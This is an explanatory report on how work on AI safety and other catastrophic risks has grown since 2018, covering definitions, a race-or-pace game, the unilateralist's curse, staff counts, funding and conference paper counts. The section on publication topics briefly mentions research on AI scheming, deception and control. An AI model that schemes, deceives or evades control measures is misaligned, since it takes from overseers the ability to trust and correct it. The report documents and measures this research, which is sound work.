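# Work on AI and other catastrophic risks since 2018: how it has grown, and whether it is converging enough to coordinate

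## What do growth, consensus and coordination mean here?

Work on catastrophic risks from advanced technology is a young field of research and policy. It covers the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or some later invention could kill a large part of humanity. Since about 2018 the number of researchers, organisations and papers has grown quickly, and AI accounts for most of the growth. This growth does not show whether people in the field agree with one another more than they used to, or whether companies and governments have changed what they do.

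### Terms

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a significant fraction of humanity or does comparable damage to well-being worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent catastrophe of similar size. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a global collapse without recovery and a long-lasting world dictatorship as examples of such a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a volume he co-edited in 2008 made "global catastrophic risk" widely known. Definitions still vary, as Jehn and colleagues note, and nobody has settled how large a "significant fraction" is, so two people who expect much the same future can give very different probabilities of a "catastrophe".

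AI safety is research and policy work on preventing severe harm from capable AI systems, including misuse and loss of control. Everyone who counts the field defines it slightly differently. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) uses the term only for making systems reliably do what their designers and users intend, and treats deliberate misuse as a separate subject. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) covers "AI existential safety", which includes only dangers at least comparable to human extinction. A specialist in AI-assisted hacking would count under the first definition but not the other two.

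AI ethics is research on harms such as bias, unfairness and unaccountable use, mostly in systems already deployed. It was the more established concern in 2018, when Brundage and colleagues remarked that work on AI and society had paid more attention to unintended harms such as algorithmic bias than to deliberate attacks.

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work, or several people's part-time work adding up to it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford counted its two project managers as 1.5 FTE in its annual report for 2018. The difference between headcount and FTE matters in a field where many people divide their time between safety and other work.

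### The field around 2018

A handful of institutes did much of the work in 2018. The oldest of the university centres was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005. It had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years and about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic, according to a history by one of its former researchers (Sandberg 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). In 2018 the American foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, but limits on hiring left much of it unspent. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, while the field was still expanding. In its closing statement, FHI took comfort that AI companies, government agencies and other research centres had taken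 up its topics. An institute has reason to describe its own end that way, but the closure does show that one organisation's fortunes are a poor guide to the field's.

Several of the other institutes had close ties to FHI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began at Cambridge in 2012, with FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its founding executive director. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded GovAI inside FHI in 2018 as the successor to a 2017 Oxford programme and a group at Yale, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, worked on the technical side. Outside the universities there were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had started in 2000 under another name, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised conferences and made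 grants. Funding also came from few sources. GovAI named Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among its funders for 2018, and both had funded FHI.

The report on malicious use, published in February 2018, shows what this small field was like. Of its 26 authors, eleven worked at FHI or CSER and three at OpenAI, and the rest came from places such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm done with technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They argued that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, such as fraudulent messages tailored to a single victim, and make new ones possible, such as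 a swarm of thousands of small drones that no human team could steer. They also argued that it would help governments watch and manipulate their citizens.

Their four main recommendations were so general that it would be hard to show anyone had broken them. They said that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, that researchers should take seriously the harmful uses of their work as well as the good ones, that the field should borrow good practice from areas like computer security, and that more kinds of people should join the discussion. They also noted that workshop participants did not necessarily endorse every finding. They deliberately left out one danger they called real and urgent, a "race to the bottom" in which competing developers cut back on safety to get ahead.

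### Agreement, coordination and four tests

"Consensus" can mean agreement on the risk or agreement on measures, and one often exists without the other. Agreement on the risk is a shared belief that a danger is real and serious. Agreement on measures is shared support for a particular response, such as audits, a slower pace or a ban. Two researchers may both fear that AI will escape human control, yet one wants a ban and the other wants a careful company to build advanced AI first. People can also support the same measure because of different risks. Someone who worries about biased hiring software and someone who worries about extinction can both support outside audits, even if neither is moved by the other's reasons.

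Coordination means that parties adjust what they do because others do the same, and outsiders can check this against their behaviour. Signing a statement is at most evidence of agreement, even for the Asilomar Principles of 2017, whose signatories committed themselves to avoiding an arms race. Parties can also behave similarly without coordinating, as when three companies each delay a product because of their own technical troubles.

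Four tests follow from these distinctions.

1. Do estimates of the risk narrow? The spread matters more than the average here. If the typical estimate doubles while individual answers still run from near zero to near certainty, people have become more worried without coming to agree. The group must also stay comparable, because a field that recruits mainly worried people will show narrower estimates whatever the evidence.
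2. Do separate communities work together? Joint papers, mutual citation and careers that cross from one community to the other are good evidence. Names side by side under an open letter are weaker, since signing costs little.
3. Do joint texts become more specific? A specific text lays down who must do what, by when and above which threshold. The recommendations of February 2018 make a useful baseline, because they did none of this.
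4. Does conduct change in ways outsiders can check? A developer might delay a release, admit inspectors or give up a profitable product, and somebody without a stake in the company should be able to confirm it.

Estimates can narrow, communities can merge and statements can become sharper without any developer changing its behaviour. A small example from game theory shows why.

### Pace or race

In this example, two frontier developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace or to race. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The hypothetical payoffs below show how good each outcome is for each developer overall, with its fear of a catastrophe already included.

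| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both developers like mutual pacing best. But A has to choose without knowing what B will do. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will pace. Then A can expect:

- from pacing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

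Pacing is the better choice when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* > 2/3. If A is only 60% confident that B will pace, it can expect 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both pace. B faces the same calculation about A. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The obstacle is trust, since both developers already see that pacing would be good. They may lack only a credible way to see what the other is doing.

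If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release a much better system would capture most of the market, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2. Pacing, worth 4*p*, would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. A should race even if it is certain that B will pace, because 5 is more than 4. The same is true for B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs already account for the danger, so the two companies will race even if they agree entirely about it.

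Only a change in the payoffs helps at this point, most obviously a penalty for racing. If the penalty is more than 2 points, pacing is better whatever the other developer does. A penalty between 1 and 2 points turns the game back into a Stag Hunt. At 1.5 points, for example, pacing is better once *p* exceeds 1/2. Someone must be able to detect racing and impose the penalty.

The example is a special case of an argument that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which took up the race to the bottom that the 2018 report had set aside. All three worked at OpenAI, so they were writing about a competition that included their employer. In most industries, they argue, customers, courts and regulators make it expensive to sell unsafe products. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but they do not compete by skipping trials,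 most plausibly because these pressures have raised the minimum safety standard. The pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, regulators struggle to do so, and much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example. High trust is *p* itself. The remaining four are payoffs, and in the first version of the game a change of one point in any of them lowers the confidence that A needs in B from 2/3 to 1/2:

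- shared upside: mutual pacing is worth 5 instead of 4
- low exposure: a lone pacer still gets 1 instead of 0
- low advantage: a lone racer gets 2 instead of 3
- shared downside: mutual racing is worth 1 instead of 2

Agreement on the risk works mainly through the last of these. Developers who believe that an unrestrained race would end badly will value it less, so they will need less trust in each other before they hold back. Uneven belief can make matters worse, because a company that sees little danger has little reason to hold back, and a more cautious rival that realizes this becomes less willing to do so itself. A close contest also makes developers less willing to hold back, because a small lead then brings a larger reward.

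Askell and colleagues suggest four strategies for companies: correct mistaken beliefs about rivals and risks, do safety research jointly, open more of the development process to oversight, and reward or punish developers according to their safety standards. Experience in two older industries suggests that the last strategy matters a good deal. American nuclear operators inspect one another through their own industry body, and observers generally judge this scheme more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. That fits the penalty calculation, though two industries are thin evidence. The paper relies on reasoning and analogy and has no data on how AI companies behave. It also assumes that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate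 advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit may be wrong, since latecomers in other markets have often done better than pioneers.

A game with two players and two moves leaves out a lot. Cooperation comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety unintentionally, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. Askell and colleagues acknowledge all of this about their own, more general model. Real developers also interact repeatedly, which improves the prospects for cooperation because one that races today can expect retaliation later. (If AI advanced in a single sudden leap, the contest would be closer to one round.) There are more than two developers, they are not all in one country, and competition law limits what they may agree on, although a shared minimum safety standard would leave them free to compete on everything else. Most seriously, the game leaves out the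 public. It counts only the developers' payoffs, but a catastrophe would mostly harm people with no stake in either company, so an outcome that suits both developers could still be far too dangerous for everyone else.

### The unilateralist's curse

In the pace-or-race game, self-interest causes the harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a trap in which everyone acts for the common good and disagreement causes the harm. It arises when any one of several actors can act alone in a way that affects all the others. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen think it unwise, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for all of them. The most optimistic actor decides the outcome,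 and the most optimistic of many is rather likely to have made a mistake. A developer considering whether to publish a powerful model is in the same position if several rivals have similar models.

Each of *N* actors estimates the value of the step as the true value plus a random error, and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, a single actor goes ahead about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^*N*, which is about 50% for four actors, 58% for five and 97% for twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Errors on the low side are as common as errors on the high side, but they have no effect because an actor that is too pessimistic does nothing.

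This is one reason it matters whether estimates narrow. If the standard deviation of the errors falls from 1 to 0.5, the probability that at least one of five actors takes a harmful step drops from 58% to about 11%. This assumes the errors are independent. People who all rely on the same flawed evidence will agree closely and all be wrong. The probability also rises again if more actors are able to take the step.

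Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. One way is to share evidence with the others before anyone acts. Another is to discount one's own estimate of the action's value. Under the paper's assumptions, one of four actors should go ahead only if the estimated value exceeds 1, while a lone actor would need only a value above zero. A third way is to keep one's opinion but defer to the group, through a law, a custom or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines for the work.

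Critics point out that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the war in Vietnam, would probably have kept silent if he had polled the others with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and concede that general conformity might not have improved the past. They answer that successful rebels are easier to remember than harmful ones, and that deference to authority may once have been so strong that the curse did some good by offsetting it. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes the concession. Another, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, calls it a mistake to think that the curse afflicts agents as such. The original paper supports this, since actors who allow for the number of others can largely escape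 the curse even without talking to them. The appeal to history is strongest where society can correct an error afterwards, and it offers little reassurance about a step that nobody can reverse.

The curse also works in reverse when a decision needs everyone's consent. The most pessimistic party then decides the outcome, and a worthwhile agreement fails because one of twenty members misjudges it. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council holds such a veto, as does every signatory of a treaty that enters into force only when all have ratified it. A pause in AI development that depended on every leading developer and government would face both problems, because any one of them could prevent it by refusing to join or end it by defecting later.

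## How many people and organisations work on AI safety?

About 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, compared with about 400 in 2022. Both figures come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which updates his count from three years earlier. No statistical office treats AI safety as an occupation, so any count means listing the organisations by hand and guessing how many people at each one to include.

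### The counts for 2022 and 2025

McAleese divides the field into technical and non-technical work. Technical work is research on AI systems themselves, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous abilities. Non-technical work is policy, governance and advocacy. The last column of the table gives the constant yearly growth rate that would turn the 2022 figure into the 2025 one.

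| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

To find organisations for the 2025 count, he used web searches and Google's AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research. He then looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and settled on a number that he describes as an intuitive guess. Where only part of an institute worked on AI safety, he also guessed the fraction.

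He listed 70 technical organisations employing 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations that were still active, and 45 non-technical organisations employing 489 FTEs. He later revised these figures to 604 FTEs at active technical organisations and 500 FTEs at 49 non-technical ones, which leaves the rounded totals unchanged.

The largest entry is Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. The European AI Office has 50, and Anthropic and GovAI have 40 each. McAleese also lists a few individual researchers as organisations of one. Six bodies are on both lists, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Apart Research, a non-profit, is on the technical list twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese called this a mistake when a reader asked about it. Without the repeats, the 115 entries come to about 108 organisations.

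Most of the organisations are young. Only 13 of the 70 technical entries and 14 of the 45 non-technical ones date from 2018 or earlier, and more than half of each list dates from 2022 or later. Governments had no such bodies in 2018. The British institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, date from 2023, and the European AI Office from 2024. McAleese's guesses at the number of relevant staff in these three add up to 135 FTEs, about an eighth of the field.

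### How fast the field has grown

The 40% in the table is well above the long-run trend that McAleese calculated. He fitted curves to the number of active organisations and FTEs in each year from 2010 to 2025. The best fit for technical work was exponential growth of 24% a year in organisations and 21% in FTEs. A straight line fitted the non-technical numbers well. He equates it to about 30% a year, which can only be an average, since percentage growth along a straight line falls over time.

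The technical rows of the table show growth of 26% a year, not far from the 21% trend. The jump from 100 to 500 non-technical FTEs raises total growth to 40%, but much of that jump comes from listing more organisations. In 2022 McAleese named twelve non-technical organisations. In 2025 he added thirteen that had already existed in 2022, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 128 FTEs between them. If he had counted them in 2022 at their present size, non-technical growth would be about 30% a year and total growth about 28%. Some of the thirteen have probably grown since 2022, so this correction is a little too large.

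On the technical side, a change in who was counted has the opposite effect. The 2022 count included about 80 people who did not belong to any named organisation, such as independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes, but the 2025 list has no entry for them.

The 21% trend understates growth because its early figures are too high. McAleese had no staff numbers for past years, so he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. Google DeepMind has 30 technical FTEs on the list, so the model counts 30 there in 2010, the year the company began. It also counts 40 at GovAI from 2018, when GovAI had only just started. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of work in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high.

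The early years also have the opposite error, an undercount, because he compiled the list from organisations that exist now. Only three technical entries have a closing date, all in 2024, and one of them is the Future of Humanity Institute. Other AI safety groups very likely closed before then, and a group that ran from 2016 to 2019, for example, is probably missing from the list.

The evidence doesn't show exactly how these two errors balance, but the number of technical staff has probably grown by between 24% and 46% a year since 2018. The lower rate is based on growth over seven years from 134 FTEs, the number listed for the thirteen technical bodies from 2018 or earlier, to 620. The higher rate, which covers 2017 to 2025, is based on an estimate of about 30 technical researchers in 2017 by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He later admitted that this figure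 was off the top of his head, and his estimate for 2022 in the same thread was about 100, which he soon raised to 300.

In 2022, McAleese forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22% fewer than the 620 he later counted. His model assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from its founding to its size in 2022, which gave a growth rate of 28% a year for technical researchers. The longer list used in 2025 explains some of the difference, but the curve was also too low from the start, since it passed through about 200 researchers in 2022, when he had counted nearly 300. Three years of 28% growth from 300 gives 629, much closer to his 2025 count, although some of that may be luck because the two counts used different lists. About eighteen months after the first count, a commenter replying in the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* applied the same rate to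 the whole field and arrived at 580 people, but warned that academia had probably grown faster.

Google Scholar profiles provide evidence that does not depend on any list of organisations. Researchers choose the labels on their own profiles, and McAleese found 45 people with the label "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Researchers' choices depend partly on fashion, and not everyone who studies AI governance studies catastrophic risks. Still, a rise this large makes it unlikely that the growth in non-technical work is due only to better searching.

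### Objections to the count

McAleese's figure of 1,100 counts people at organisations he could identify as working on AI safety. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that this leaves out many academics who work on safety more or less full-time but do not call it that. He added that his own centre, listed with 10 FTEs, had about 18. McAleese accepted the general point. His count would exclude someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between benchmarks and new alignment methods.

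The same critic noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. Only one of the 70 technical entries, a research group at Peking University, is Chinese. McAleese asked readers for organisations he had overlooked, and they sent several he had never come across.

Another reader estimated the size of the gap from the revisions. McAleese's figures for past years had gone up between the two posts, which suggested that he keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years. If that pattern continues, the reader argued, the true technical count for 2025 is 50 to 100% higher than his, or between 900 and 1,200. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that his new assumption of constant size raises the early figures by itself. He is right about that, which weakens the reader's argument, but the 2025 list may still be incomplete.

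Some entries are too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute listed with 25 FTEs, said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very capable AI. The rest covers ethics and the humanities more broadly. McAleese offered to lower the figure. The same problem applies to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, listed with 15 FTEs each, because much of their work is closer to AI ethics than to AI safety. In 2022 McAleese defined the field as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and explicitly excluded bias. The definition seems to have broadened between the two counts, which also adds to the apparent growth.

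For the field broadly defined, 1,100 is more likely to be too low than too high. Cutting all three institutes to a quarter of their listed size would remove about 41 FTEs, and deleting the larger of the two Apart entries would remove another 40. The missing academics and Chinese groups could easily add more than those 81 FTEs, and so could the missing company staff.

It is harder to say how far off the estimate might be. For 2022, McAleese gave a best guess and a range of 140 to 761 people. He got the range by adding up the lowest plausible figures for every organisation, then the highest. This makes the range too wide, because errors at different organisations would partly cancel out. He gave no range for 2025. If the true figure for 2022 was near the top of his range, growth up to 2025 was only about 13% a year.

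### Training programmes and funding

Many people now enter technical AI safety through a fellowship, a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. One of the best known is MATS, which began in 2021 and is based mainly in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The mentors and host groups included Anthropic's alignment team, the British institute and the non-profit Redwood Research. If each fellow works for three months, 120 fellows add only about 30 FTEs over a year, so the main contribution of a programme like this is the fellows who remain in the field afterwards.

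In the announcement for its autumn 2026 programme, MATS (2026) reported that it had 527 alumni and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. A tenth had co-founded an AI safety start-up that was still active. The MATS website now gives 75% for everyone who finished before 2026. The figure may be lower because it includes the 2025 fellows, who have had less time to find work, or because jobs are becoming harder to get. Programmes have an interest in reporting high percentages, and these graduates were a select group who might have entered the field anyway.

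Smaller programmes are also very selective. Pivotal, another research fellowship, usually accepts about 3% of applicants and has had 129 alumni in seven cohorts. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses LinkedIn to trace more than 600 alumni of several such programmes. Its author thinks this is between a third and a half of the total, which implies 1,200 to 1,800 alumni. He warns that he worked quickly and had to judge for himself who counted as working in AI safety. People who found a job in the field may also be more likely to mention the fellowship on their profile.

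The number of people training for AI safety work is now large compared with the number already doing it. An unpublished tally from April 2026 suggests that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year. If a third of them found full-time work in AI safety, they would outnumber all the technical staff McAleese counted in 2025. The field probably could not absorb so many at once. Hiring managers say they lack senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they look for people who need little supervision. Experienced managers and operations staff are also scarce, which limits how quickly organisations can expand even when they have the money.

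Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably still supplies well over half of the charitable funding for AI safety. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, estimates that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and says they pass up promising projects because they have no time to assess them. Funders have also been hiring. Longview Philanthropy, a smaller funder, went from four to ten grantmakers in a year, while Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. The funding figures exclude what companies and governments spend on their own staff, so charitable funding is a poor measure of total spending.

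Some people in the field expect the next large source of donations to be Anthropic employees, who own shares in the company. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and was worth about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Large donations from its employees would make the field less dependent on a single foundation, but more of the organisations that scrutinise AI companies would then be funded by money made at one of them.

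### Safety staff inside AI companies

McAleese's figures for companies have attracted particular doubt. He estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have 105 FTEs working on AI safety, 85 technical and 20 non-technical. One reader thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese had based the company figures partly on research agendas and publications, and he conceded that he might have missed recent growth and employees who work on safety part of the time.

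A count from March 2026 is much higher. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the leading AI companies how many people they had working on safety, and they declined to tell her. For her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, 119 of them at Anthropic, according to the reprint in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

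Glass.ai defined safety broadly, counting staff who protect systems from attack or try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and people who report bugs for a reward. Many of them would not be on McAleese's list. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the figures too low. Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, which may be true, but outsiders cannot check it. All three again refused to give their own numbers, and xAI did not reply.

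Even on this broad definition, the 373 safety staff made up only about 3.4% of the four companies' workforce, which Mint reported was more than 11,000 people. Comparisons with the wider AI workforce are much less precise. In a 2022 thread, Todd estimated that over 100,000 people were working to make AI more capable. McAleese thought this was far too high, because he would count only researchers who advance the state of the art. If Todd's figure is right, AI safety had about one person for every hundred working on capabilities in 2025, even if that larger group had not grown since 2022.

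The rest of AI has grown too. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* pointed out that OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled. The reader put growth in capabilities work at 30 to 40% a year. At that rate, technical AI safety, growing at 26%, would be shrinking as a share of all AI research. McAleese's totals imply that safety as a whole grew 40% a year, which would mean it was keeping pace or gaining slightly, but part of that 40% comes from the longer list. On balance, AI safety seems more likely to have grown more slowly than the rest of AI, though its own numbers rose steeply.

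Another reader compared the field with the 690,900 full-time equivalents in British "green jobs" in 2023, to show how tiny it is. Most green jobs are not in research, which weakens the comparison. McAleese answered that almost any comparison is possible, from the 400,000 people who worked on the Apollo programme to Newton working alone on gravity, and that a few thousand talented people have made progress on hard technical problems before. The reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

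Companies can also change their safety staff faster than outsiders can count them. In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, but within a year the team no longer existed. Anthropic, by contrast, was adding safety staff in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely, and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes this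 second group as technical staff too.

Together the two groups outnumber the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic in March, and they are more than three times the 40 on McAleese's list from the previous year. Some of them will protect the company's models from theft, which not everyone would call AI safety. The company has not said how long they will stay in their new roles, and no outsider has confirmed the figures. If the figures are accurate, one company added the equivalent of at least a tenth of the 2025 field within a few months.

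## How much AI safety research is published, and by whom?

AI safety accounted for 8.3% of the papers that the leading machine-learning conferences accepted in 2026, up from 0.3% in 2019. These figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people in the field discuss their work informally. The post classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). These conferences reject 70 to 80% of submissions and matter more in machine learning than most journals, so the count shows how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

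### The conference count

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class covers work on frontier models and on misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It contains 2,328 papers, 4.2% of the total.

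| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers accepted by the conferences rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. The conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers overall in 2026 as in 2019, and the share on safety rose 25-fold. If that share had stayed at its 2019 level, they would have accepted about 40 safety papers in 2026.

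The 25-fold figure is uncertain because it starts from only nine papers. If the model missed nine others in 2019, the share rose only 12.5-fold. Comparing 2020 with 2025 is safer, since both years include all three conferences and the starting number is a little larger. Over those five years, safety papers rose 29-fold, because the total number of accepted papers rose 3.3-fold and the share on safety rose 8.6-fold. Over either period, the number of safety papers nearly doubled each year on average.

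The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contributed, because a project that began in the following months would typically have reached one of these conferences in late 2023 or in 2024. The share has grown more slowly since then, by 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found 34 safety papers (0.5%) in 2020 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025 at ten conferences, including these three. Its totals are larger because ten conferences accept more papers (20,160 in 2025), but the shares are close because both counts define safety in nearly the same way. Both counts also relied on DeepSeek models, so they may contain the same mistakes.

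The figures for 2026 are incomplete because NeurIPS does not meet until December, and the post had not been updated by early September. If NeurIPS accepts about 5,300 papers, as it did in 2025, and 8.3% of them concern safety, the 2026 total will be about 1,440 safety papers. The share of papers on safety would barely change, since it has been similar at all three conferences.

### What the papers study

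The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. Six of them account for almost nine papers in ten.

| Topic | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 13% |
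| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Protections that block harmful use | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other topics | | 267 | 11% |

Some of the topics most closely tied to catastrophe are among those with the fewest papers. The conferences accepted 34 papers on scheming and deception by AI systems, 26 on policy and governance, nine on control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and three on biological risk. The numbers are low partly because some researchers publish elsewhere. A political scientist, for example, has little reason to submit to ICML. But verifying an agreement to limit dangerous AI would require good tests for dangerous abilities. Such tests are a technical subject, and these conferences still accepted only 55 papers on them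 in eight years.

The mix of topics has changed since 2020. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic until 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous abilities, research on deception and monitoring of models in use all started from almost nothing. But the early figures depend heavily on definitions. In Silva's count, interpretability and related work already made up more than half of safety papers in 2020, probably because Silva counted the robustness of image classifiers as reliability.

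### How much of the rise is new work?

A count like this rises when researchers do more safety work, but it can also rise when they do much the same work on a different kind of model. Silva counts attacks on image classifiers as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. A researcher who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots in 2023 would therefore have started producing safety papers without becoming any more worried about catastrophe. Many researchers moved to language models at about that time, which probably explains part of the jump in 2024, though the counts don't show how much.

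Classification errors are a smaller concern. In 2019 the model labelled only nine of 2,701 papers as safety. Even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly labelled only one paper in 300 as safety. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes. The true error rate in 2026 may be higher, because more papers now sit near the boundary. A method for stopping a chatbot from inventing facts, for example, could count as safety or as reliability. The authors acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy, and they publish the model's reasoning for every safety paper so that others can challenge it. They did not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because language models judged this badly and people sometimes disagreed about it.

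A broader definition would produce a very different total. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification that counted robustness and verification generally as safety. Only 27% of the papers that were safety under the earlier definition also counted as safety under Silva's.

The definition also affects when the rise seems to begin. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched three academic databases for work published between 1985 and 2019, and found a marked increase from 2015. It included ethics, privacy, fairness and policy, and refined its search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. Interpretability contributed most to the growth. Policy had hardly any papers before 2018, while research on aligning AI with human values was growing quickly from a very small base.

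Many of the papers Juric and colleagues counted probably had little to do with catastrophic risk. Common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems, which are used for ordinary prediction and control tasks, and the journal with the most technical articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Researchers were already trying to make everyday AI easier to explain, in fields such as medicine and transport, several years before many of them turned to frontier models. Juric and colleagues cautioned that they had not read all the papers and that growth in the number of journals and conferences could inflate the trend. They also complained of a severe lack of concrete policy proposals.

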